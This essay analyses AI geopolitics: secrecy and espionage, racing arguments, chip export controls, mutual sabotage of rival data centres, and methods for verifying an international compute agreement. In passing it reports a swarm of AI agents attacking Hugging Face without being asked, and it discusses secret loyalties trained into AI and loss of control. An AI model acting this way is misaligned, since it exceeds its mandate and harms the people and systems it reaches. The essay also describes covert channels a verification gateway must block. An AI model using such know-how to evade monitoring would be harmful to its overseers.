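Deception is also harder to sustain the longer it has to last. If a rival has a one-in-ten chance of seeing through it each month, the deception survives three months with probability 0.9^3 ≈ 0.73, but two years with probability 0.9^24 ≈ 0.08. A government might be able to hide the last few months of progress inside a project that everyone knows about, but probably not the years of building that come first. A rival that uncovered the deception would have good reason to assume the worst about whatever it still couldn't see.

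Deceiving thieves is more practical. According to Help Net Security, the agencies advise American companies to secretly route suspected distillers to weaker models and, after confirming abuse, to alter the answers they receive. A rival that suspects this is happening can't fully trust what it copies.

### The Manhattan Project's leaks

Katzke and Futerman point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, passed details of its design to Soviet intelligence. Stalin already knew about the project when President Truman hinted to him in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon.

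The Soviet Union closely followed the American bomb design but did not test a bomb until August 1949, four years after the first American test. It had the methods, but it also needed uranium, reactors and factories. The United States failed to keep either its methods or the project's existence secret, and it kept its lead mainly because the physical work was slow. Chips might play a similar role in AI, since stolen weights are of little use without enough computers to run them. But a country that already had the computers could probably have a stolen model working within days.

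The Soviet Union also did not attack during the four years when only the United States had the bomb, but this is only weak evidence that the second branch of the dilemma is too pessimistic. The United States had few bombs at first and the Soviet army was enormous, so the American monopoly fell well short of the decisive advantage that Katzke and Futerman assume.

### One project or several

Governments could try to tighten security by merging all Western AGI development into a single project. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) says that a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and probably access to the government's best protection. But the note also says that the project would be a more attractive target, and that rivals might attack it earlier, before its defences were ready. If it grew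 very large, it would also have more staff and buildings for spies to exploit.

If three projects each have an independent 10 per cent chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 27 per cent. Merging them reduces that chance if the single project's risk stays near 10 per cent, but increases it if the project's importance attracts so many foreign spies that its risk rises above 27 per cent.

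Centralising AI development would improve defences against theft, but it would also give China, which has the resources for serious attacks, more reason to mount them. Forethought can't say which effect would be larger. China might also centralise its own work in response, so the American lead might not grow. The balance is clearer for criminals and other thieves with few resources, because better defences would stop most of them however much they wanted the weights. Centralisation therefore seems better suited to keeping AI away from criminals than from a rival great power.

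Strict security has other drawbacks. Katzke and Futerman warn that intense surveillance of staff could deter talented researchers, and that a highly centralised project would be easier to disable with one military attack. The government could get some of the security without these problems by giving several companies strong protection or requiring them to have it.

### Costs at home

Secrecy makes it harder for anyone outside a project to notice that its AI is unsafe. Competing companies have some incentive to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Forethought notes that with a single project, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice. The harm depends heavily on what the project hides. Outside testers can learn a lot by questioning a model whose weights are secret, but only if they know the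 model exists.

Legislators have a similar problem. In 1943, when Truman was a senator investigating military spending, the Secretary of War persuaded him to leave the Manhattan Project's plants alone. Truman learned the details only after he became president. Congress can handle secrets better now. The House committees that investigated Chinese models received classified briefings, and their report has a classified annex. But legislators can't discuss classified material with voters or most independent experts, and they will find it hard to ask good questions about a programme when its own officials are their main source of information.

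The most serious risk of secrecy is the power it could give to whoever controls the system. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to defeat foreign armies would also make a coup at home much more likely to succeed. This matters especially to people who want the United States to win in order to protect democracy, because an American victory might not protect it if a small group built the system quickly and secretly.

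Centralisation would probably make this worse. A single project would work closely with the government and have no domestic competitor with similar AI. It would also have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, so the gap between insiders and everyone else could widen. Forethought also worries about secret loyalties, where someone secretly trains an AI to serve a particular person. Under a single project, fewer independent experts would be able to find them.

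As safeguards, the project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access, and the law could bar it from political lobbying or investing in the media. But a powerful single project might ignore its rules, and it would not face the competition that forces companies to offer people something useful to survive. Mainly for this reason, Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, though it stresses how uncertain this is. Keeping several companies would be no guarantee either, since a government with enough legal power could secretly compel all of them.

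### Criminals and terrorists

Supporters of secrecy can answer that dangerous AI needs protection in either future, because criminals and terrorists would threaten both a dominant United States and a world of several balanced powers. Safeguards built into the models help little once the weights are public. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping them from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The committee also describes a series of breaches at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Skilled hackers broke into banks long before such tools existed, so it is hard to say how much difference the AI made.

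This is a good argument for guarding weights and for hiding methods that would help someone build a weapon. It is a much weaker argument for hiding how capable a system is. If a company's model is good at finding security flaws, a bank that learns this can start repairing its software, while a criminal can't do much with the news unless they can also get the model.

One country cannot keep a dangerous capability from criminals for long if another publishes a similar model. Withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders about five months to prepare before criminals could download a model comparably good at building exploits. After that, keeping the capability from criminals depended on Zhipu and the Chinese government. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. The House Homeland Security Committee treats this as a commercial danger for American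 firms that have come to rely on those models, but restrictions could also make the models harder for criminals to get.

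## Military hawkishness: racing, denial and threats

Secrecy can keep a rival from copying a model but not from doing its own research. A government that wants to stay ahead can also try to move faster (racing), keep the rival from getting chips (denial), or threaten to sabotage its data centres (threats). Some people support one of these without the others, though commentators often treat all three as a single hawkish policy. Dario Amodei, for example, now wants AI companies to slow down while Washington keeps its best chips from China. The three people who wrote the best-known plan for threatening data centres think a race for dominance would be a disaster.

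### The argument for racing

The case for racing to superintelligence has four premises:

1. Whoever builds superintelligence first gains a decisive strategic advantage.
2. If we don't build it, our rival will.
3. A rival's victory would be worse than the risks of racing.
4. We can win the race and stay in control of what we build.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the fullest version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost over 3,000 tanks and between 20,000 and 50,000 people. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could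 compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was.

Aschenbrenner expects such a lead to defeat nuclear forces too. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile. The Gulf War is poor evidence for this, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Fearon's list of countermeasures also applies to most of these methods, though Aschenbrenner could reply that a defender facing a century of progress in ten years would have no time to build decoys.

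In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected China to start racing once its leaders understood what was at stake. He thought it could then compete by building faster and stealing American algorithms. In the previous decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. If China won, its rulers could use robot soldiers and police that never disobey, so they would no longer need to fear a coup or a revolt, and their rule might become permanent. He says he prefers democracy because he doesn't know which values are right, and free societies are better at correcting their mistakes.

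Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build a long lead to reduce the danger of losing control of AI. A two-year lead would let it stop for six months at a critical moment to make its systems safer, while a two-month lead would leave no margin. He dismisses a safety treaty as "fanciful" because the incentive to cheat would be too strong. The superpowers could safely cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by keeping a few more would have gained little. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that cheated could win outright. Aschenbrenner would therefore wait until the United States was clearly winning, then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting American rules on safety and proliferation.

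By this standard the United States doesn't have a safe lead today. If it is seven months ahead and stops for six, its lead shrinks to one month. Anthropic once told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Amadori and colleagues. Neither country has gained that kind of lead over the other so far.

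The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 proposal asked Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which is less capable than superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman point out that a country might benefit from AGI mainly by using it throughout its economy, in which case getting there first would matter much less. They thought the dominant view in American politics in late 2024 was still that the United States should keep a general lead in technology, which people can want without wanting a race to superintelligence.

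### Amodei in 2024 and 2026

Amodei made a gentler case for American-led superiority in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoped they could turn this into a lasting advantage. He called the result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The physicist Max Tegmark argued in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that this strategy was against the United States' own security interests.

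By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about how fast AI should advance. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, though not to stop training them. One reason he gives is that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. The other is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

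He proposes that each leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

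His view of China has changed much less. He still says a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" and wants to keep restrictions on sales of the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) that he believes his measures would significantly widen the American lead over three to five years.

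The combination makes sense given the size of the American lead. If American companies took an extra year to reach some dangerous level of capability and Chinese companies didn't slow down, a seven-month lead would become a five-month deficit. To slow down for a year without falling behind, the United States needs either a longer lead or Chinese agreement. Amodei asks for both, and he accepts that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves, as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*.

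Seeking a longer lead may make Chinese agreement harder to get. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms commentator quoted by Sputnik, calls Amodei's position contradictory for this reason. Governments often restrict trade with countries they negotiate with, and Washington could offer to relax the chip rules as part of a deal, so the position isn't strictly contradictory. But Amodei doesn't seem to want the restrictions mainly as something to trade away.

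Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. A slightly better model doesn't obviously lead to military domination, because manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant.

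### A 10 per cent risk against a 20 per cent chance

Katzke and Futerman use an example to explain why a government might knowingly risk human extinction. The United States is about to be able to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the United States doesn't build it, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will. China would then either lose control or dominate the United States, and American leaders consider these equally bad. Building therefore halves the risk of the worst outcome, so a government that cares above all about national survival will build.

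Much depends on whether Chinese dominance is as bad as losing control. Suppose the harm from a loss of control is 1, the harm from Chinese dominance is v, and China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its system. Holding back then has an expected harm of 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9v), against 0.1 for building. The two are equal when v is about 0.44, so someone who considers Chinese dominance less than 44 per cent as bad as a loss of control should hold back, even if nothing else in the example changes.

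The physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the Manhattan Project, would have put v very low. He said it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that he would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

The example also treats the 20 per cent as fixed, but China's decision will depend partly on what the United States does. The table gives the chance of disaster, meaning either a loss of control or Chinese dominance, under several made-up assumptions:

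| What American leaders believe | Risk if the US races | Risk if it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| China has a 20% chance of building if the US holds back, and the US would certainly win a race | 10% | 20% |
| As above, but an agreement would cut China's chance of building to 5% | 10% | 5% |
| China has a 20% chance of building if the US holds back, but a 60% chance of racing if the US races, and would win a quarter of such races | 23.5% | 20% |
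| American restraint would tempt China to try, giving it a 40% chance of building | 10% | 40% |

If American racing provokes China, China wins with probability 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. The United States builds first in the other 85 per cent of cases and loses control in a tenth of them, so the probability that either China wins or the United States loses control is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.235. If haste doubled the chance of losing control, that probability would rise to 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.32.

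A hawk has to compare the chance that China builds superintelligence even if the United States holds back with the risks of racing, including losing the race and moving too fast. Rendall and colleagues think China isn't yet determined to race to superintelligence, which makes it a serious concern that American racing would provoke China to join. A hawk could answer that China would keep investing in AI whatever Washington did, or that a large American lead would persuade Beijing to give up. I would put more weight on provocation while China's intentions are unsettled, but most of that concern would disappear if China were already racing in secret.

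### What would happen to a country that raced

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence did give a decisive advantage, a country racing to build it would have to avoid a war, keep control of its system and prevent a small group from seizing power with it. Even with an 80 per cent chance of managing each, the country would have only about a 51 per cent chance of managing all three (0.8^3).

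A rival that feared for its nuclear deterrent could limit its attack to hacking or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, betting that Washington would not start a nuclear war in response. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. War games are weak evidence, since the players have nothing to lose, but Aschenbrenner also writes in a footnote in Situational Awareness that there will be "a big incentive" to disable enemy clusters before someone pulls irreversibly ahead.

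Katzke and Futerman think racing could avoid a serious risk of war only if rivals didn't understand the stakes, if the United States could deceive them, or if they believed they could win. They reject all three, for reasons that came up with the espionage dilemma. A hawk has some replies:

- **Rivals might not understand yet.** The United States could build up its lead before China wakes up. This is plausible for a quiet commercial effort, but much less so for a project that Congress debates in public. Hendrycks and colleagues add that many of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals.
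- **Deception might need to last only a few months.** Even so, the United States would be taking an enormous risk if a single spy could reveal the truth.
- **Rivals might wrongly believe they could win.** Katzke and Futerman assume that China would be confident only in a close race, but China could overestimate its own progress. The United States would then be relying on a mistake that Chinese intelligence would be working hard to correct.

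The best reply is probably that China could fully understand the stakes and still not attack. An attack on American soil would immediately risk nuclear war, whereas American dominance would be uncertain and some way off. But this reply becomes weaker as the argument that superintelligence is decisive becomes more convincing. A hawk who believes that an American victory would leave China helpless must also believe that China would accept helplessness rather than risk a nuclear war.

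Aschenbrenner's offer of non-interference is meant to make losing more acceptable to China. But a country with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promises without consequences, and China would know this. He would also have the United States make the offer when its victory had become clear, which is when China would have the strongest reason to attack. An earlier offer would be more useful, especially if it let China keep a working nuclear deterrent, but then the United States would give up the dominance it had raced for.

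On loss of control, Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive system would have to be far ahead of every other AI system, which suggests very rapid progress and little time to develop new methods of control. Aschenbrenner's answer of a long lead is reasonable in principle, but it would not work if a rival kept up or if the leader chose to use the lead to go faster.

Katzke and Futerman think that guarding against a coup at home might require the AI system to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers should, and that working out how would take time and public debate. A hawk can answer that American institutions would still be safer owners of the system than the Chinese Communist Party. That may well be true, but it is an argument for building safeguards before racing, and a government in a hurry is likely to postpone them.

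### Denying chips to China

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022. As of autumn 2026, it still restricts the most advanced chips and equipment, but the policy has become less strict. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach counts looser export controls among the developments that Aschenbrenner failed to predict.

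Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy and a former Biden official, argues for the controls in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He distinguishes three races: to build the best models, to spread them around the world, and to put them to use. Chips matter in all three, and he thinks hardware will remain an American advantage for several years. He also assumes that Chinese technology companies will give the Chinese military whatever AI they sell to everyone else. Anthropic competes with those companies, so it also has a commercial interest in the policy.

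The effect of the controls is hard to measure because nobody knows how far Chinese AI would have got without them, but costs allow a rough estimate. In 2024 Aschenbrenner estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B chip gave a third to a half of the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip. Amodei says in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* that the cost of a model of given quality falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a twofold disadvantage would amount to a delay of six months (log 2 / log 4 = 0.5 years), and a threefold one to about nine and a half months.

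This estimate is close to the actual gap of about seven months, but the match is weak evidence that the controls caused the gap, because Chinese companies have also spent less, copied American models and bought some foreign chips, and Aschenbrenner's prices are two years old. Still, the estimate suggests that more expensive chips would delay China by months rather than years.

Aschenbrenner doubted that higher production costs would stop China. By his figures, production costs are less than 20 per cent of what Nvidia charges for a chip, and chips account for at most 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre. Tripling production costs would therefore add at most 2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 24 per cent to the cost of a data centre. A shortage would matter more, because extra money won't help if Chinese factories can't make enough good chips. Aschenbrenner considered how many they could make a critical open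 question.

The evidence on whether the controls have worked is mixed. KPBS reports that Chinese models are often cheaper to use than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable, which suggests that the controls have not crippled Chinese AI. But a country also needs enough chips to run its models, and Chhabra's point about putting AI to use suggests that a shortage could hurt more once millions of people and thousands of military units want to run them at the same time.

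The controls also have political drawbacks. China's foreign ministry answered Amodei's essay by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and its commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in AI. Beijing would probably object to any restriction, so these statements don't prove that the policy makes agreement impossible. A more practical concern is that the controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own chips. If they did, the United States would lose both its technological advantage and a concession it could have offered in negotiations.

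Denial can also have a much narrower purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced chips as they track uranium, to keep the chips from terrorists and small pariah states. The United States and China could both support that, since neither gains if a terrorist group has a powerful hacking AI. Governments could use the same tracking system to enforce a ban on sales to China or a joint policy with China against smugglers.

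### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rival powers will stop one another from racing to dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their reasoning goes like this:

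1. A state that rushes to build superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If it keeps control, it can dominate them. If it loses control, the AI may kill everyone.
2. Rivals can find out about the project by spying on it.
3. They can damage it far more easily than its owner can protect it.
4. The owner expects them to do so, and therefore doesn't try to gain a monopoly.

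The sabotage could start quietly, with insiders tampering with training data or hackers making a training run go slightly wrong so that the finished model performs worse than expected. If that failed, a rival could openly attack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant, then bomb the data centre itself, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

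Protecting a large project would be difficult. Above-ground data centres have no defence against hypersonic missiles, and an underground one could take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars. Rivals would have years to sabotage the construction, and hackers or disloyal staff could still compromise the data centre once it was finished.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments keep the arrangement stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres away from cities, improving their cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, and agreeing not to fortify their AI projects. The last recommendation resembles the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

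This plan is plainly hawkish, yet it is called the "Multipolar Strategy". It rejects a Manhattan-style project on the grounds that China would not wait quietly for it to finish, and it would use the threat of force to stop anyone from gaining a monopoly. A government can therefore use hawkish means to preserve a balance of power, but those means don't guarantee one. If the United States became much better than China at both sabotage and protecting its own data centres, it could use MAIM to win the race by wrecking every Chinese project and finishing its own.

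Rivals have to notice a dangerous project in time to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI systems that take over AI research entirely, which they think could make it ten times faster. At that speed, a rival that took four months to discover the project and decide what to do would face the equivalent of 40 months of progress at the earlier rate.

Rivals could also attack a harmless project. If four countries were capable of sabotage, and each had a 5 per cent chance per year of mistaking an ordinary project for a bid for dominance, the annual chance of at least one mistaken attack would be 1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 19 per cent. Inspections would help with both kinds of error, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand them.

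**Escalation.** An attack on a data centre could start a war. Suppose a rival considers war as bad as being dominated. Let p be its estimate of the chance that the project would lead to domination, s the chance that an attack would stop the project, and w the chance that the attack would cause a war. Attacking is worthwhile if s × p > w, or p > w/s. For a missile strike with s = 0.6 and w = 0.2, p must be above one third. For a cyberattack with s = 0.5 and w = 0.05, p must be above one tenth.

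Better cyberattacks therefore make the threat more believable, but they also make it more tempting to attack on the basis of doubtful evidence. They also may not deter anyone. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider useful for hiding sabotage. But a company that blames a failed run on its own software learns nothing about its rival's resolve and will try again. To deter future projects, the attacker has to let the owner know what happened, which again risks retaliation.

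Sabotage may also delay a project without ending it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium. An AI company could recover faster if it kept copies of its model in several places and spread its training across many data centres.

History gives some reason to doubt that great powers would carry out such threats against each other. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but it held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to respond with. Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly answer that a few Chinese bombs didn't threaten to make the United States helpless, whereas a Chinese superintelligence might.

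**Red lines.** It is much harder to tell when AI development has gone too far than to recognise a missile attack in a nuclear standoff. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish fully autonomous AI research from research in which AI only assists, but companies will probably move gradually from one to the other. Amodei writes that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, is already starting to happen across the industry. Chinese officials could take this as a warning that American companies are approaching the line, or they could dismiss it as marketing. Liu Shaoshan, a former colleague of Amodei's, told Global Times that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to exaggerate how powerful AI is.

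A vague red line can encourage a state to go a little further each month, since no single step seems worth a war. A precise one, such as a limit on the computing used for a training run, is easier to enforce, but better algorithms would soon make it outdated. The two governments would have to keep revising the line together, and they would need enough information about each other's projects to do so.

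Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last decades. States will want the benefits of more capable AI, and a state that lets inspectors confirm that its project is safe gives rivals less reason to sabotage it.

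## Verification: checking what a rival is building

Inspectors who had to confirm that a rival's AI project was safe would need to answer three questions. Does the rival have chips that it hasn't declared? What are its declared chips doing? Is anyone carrying on banned research that needs only a few chips? Each question needs different methods. A satellite image can show a data centre but not what its computers are calculating, and monitoring a declared data centre doesn't reveal undeclared ones.

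Governments can't rely only on what AI developers report about themselves. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, notes that existing rules in the European Union, the United States and China require developers to report on what their systems can do, but adds that these reports don't replace outside checks.

### The MIRI draft agreement

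The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a good proposal to test the methods on. Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, all at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, want to postpone superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states through a council in which both must agree, and a technical body would do the daily work.

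The draft limits how much arithmetic anyone may use to train a model, counted in single operations:

- **More than 10^24 operations:** nobody may train a new model on this scale.
- **More than 10^23:** nobody may give a model that already exists this much further training.
- **More than 10^22:** developers need approval beforehand and must accept monitoring.
- **Less than that:** developers can do as they like.

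These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, took about 3×10^24 operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 and Grok 4 about 5×10^26, or 20 and 500 times the limit for new models. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because training methods improve every year, so the same amount of computing produces more capable models. The limits would still let people use existing models.

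The rules for the middle band would be unfamiliar to today's AI industry. An American start-up that wanted to train a model with 5×10^22 operations would have to give the technical body access to its code and data. It would then need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre, and either could refuse. The start-up could use only training methods on an approved list.

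Scher and colleagues measure chips in H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip that was the industry standard for some years. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, list them and move them if necessary. They would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count until inspectors certified their destruction. The 16-chip limit is meant to leave cheats with hardware too slow to be useful, since 16 H100s at realistic speeds would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

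The draft also bans research that would make general AI models more capable or would undermine the checks. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, and that their agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, cost industry and investors money, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. A system for tracking chips and researchers could also help an authoritarian government, though they consider this less dangerous than letting perhaps one to ten people control a superintelligence.

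They think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the ban despite these drawbacks. Someone who puts the chance far lower could reasonably reject the ban and still want the verification methods, because they could enforce a looser limit just as well.

### Finding undeclared chips

Chips that have not yet been made are the easiest to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm its arrival at a declared data centre. If inspectors couldn't track a factory's output, governments could halt production there.

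Koopmanschap and Barten believe this would work today. Thieves might still divert chips in transit, and Washington would need inspectors inside Chinese plants because China's SMIC also makes AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the two governments would check each other's domestic enforcement.

Chips that are already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and researchers can trace 15.7 million of those to the company that owns them. But a sales record doesn't show where a chip is now. Epoch has located the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large sites.

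Investigators could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on what a secret programme could own. It is uncomfortably high, because a million chips as fast as an H100 could train a model like Grok 4 in about two weeks. They would need about a gigawatt of electricity, so the owner would probably have to spread them over many sites.

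To find a hidden site in satellite images, analysts look mainly for its cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres, but it will have rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers beside it. That is unusual for a building of this size. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

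Utility records can reveal a data centre because it draws almost the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and cold stores have similar patterns. The investigator also needs help from the rival's power companies, and a site with its own generators may not appear in their records. A site that uses only 100 kilowatts is almost impossible to find this way, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much.

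Koopmanschap and Barten estimated in July 2026 that investigators could find most facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody was trying to hide them. The chance of finding a facility drops sharply below that size.

To see what a cheat could do at a site of that size, start with the speed of the chips. An H100 can do at most about 9.9×10^14 operations a second, but chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so a realistic figure is 4×10^14. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, which gives

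10,000 × 4×10^14 × 2.6×10^6 ≈ 10^25 operations a month.

The table gives the time that sites of different sizes would need at that speed.

| H100-equivalents | To reach MIRI's 10^24 limit | To match GPT-4's training | To match Grok 4's training | What an observer might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 6 days | 5 months | A site that is very hard to conceal |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 2 months | 4 years | Unusually large cooling equipment |
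| 1,000 | 1 month | 19 months | 40 years | Chillers like a hospital's |
| 100 | 10 months | 16 years | 400 years | Nothing distinctive |

Satellites would therefore be quite good at preventing a secret training run the size of Grok 4's, but nearly useless for enforcing the MIRI limit. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would set the limit at 10^27 operations, which a 10,000-chip site would need about eight years to reach. Looser limits like these are easier to verify. The draft's 16-chip rule would be far harder, because a site needs about 600 times that many chips before analysts can reliably spot it from orbit. Enforcing the rule would depend almost entirely on registers, sales records and informers.

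The times in the table also overstate how hard cheating is, because a cheater could start from one of the many capable models that are already free to download. In about seven hours, a 10,000-chip site could exceed the draft's limit on further training for such a model.

The 10,000-chip estimate is shaky because it rests on a single open study. In that study, a computer program that classified buildings found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are very little evidence, and intelligence agencies may well do better than the program. If owners try to hide their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A government could, for example, build it inside a steelworks that already needs a lot of power and cooling.

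Better training methods will also make the estimate less useful. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If a model needs a 10,000-chip site today, then next year a 3,300-chip site could train it just as quickly, and the year after, a 1,100-chip site could. The cooling equipment at that last site would look like a hospital's, so an agreement that relied on satellites might work for only about two years unless it also slowed research.

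### Watching declared chips

Once the chips are in a known building, inspectors can always shut them down by cutting the power. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort that makes the rest of the system credible. But governments will want to keep using AI, so inspectors need a way to tell permitted work from banned work while the chips are running.

Inspectors could live on site, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure how much power and memory the chips use. Training a new model and answering customers' questions tend to produce different patterns of use. But a determined owner could probably disguise one as the other, and the patterns don't reveal which model is running.

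A stronger approach is to make the owner commit to a record of everything the cluster sends and receives, and then check samples of it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that would do this:

1. Every data cable between the cluster and the outside world passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway computes a hash of the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the data, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the data.
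3. The rival government receives only the hashes. The owner keeps the data.
4. The rival later picks some hashes at random. The owner must send the matching data to a separate secure facility, which checks whether the declared work really produces that traffic.

The final check requires someone to rerun the work. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) suggests that each government supply computers it trusts. Both sets would repeat the work, and the two sides would compare the results. If the owner had secretly trained a model and sent it out through the cables, some of the traffic wouldn't match anything the owner had declared.

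Neither the American nor the Chinese government would trust a gateway that the other had built. Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid this problem with optical splitters, simple components that divide the light in a fibre so that each side gets its own copy of the signal. The owner can then check that only hashes leave for the rival government, and the rival can check that nobody has tampered with the hashes, without either having to trust a processor that the other made.

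The gateway also overwrites parts of the traffic where the owner might hide a message, such as the numbers that identify a connection. The replacements must be random, and if either side chose them, it could hide a message in them. So each side commits to a number before it sees the other's, and the gateway combines the two. Finally, the gateway releases the data on a fixed schedule, because the owner could otherwise send a message by varying the gaps between packets.

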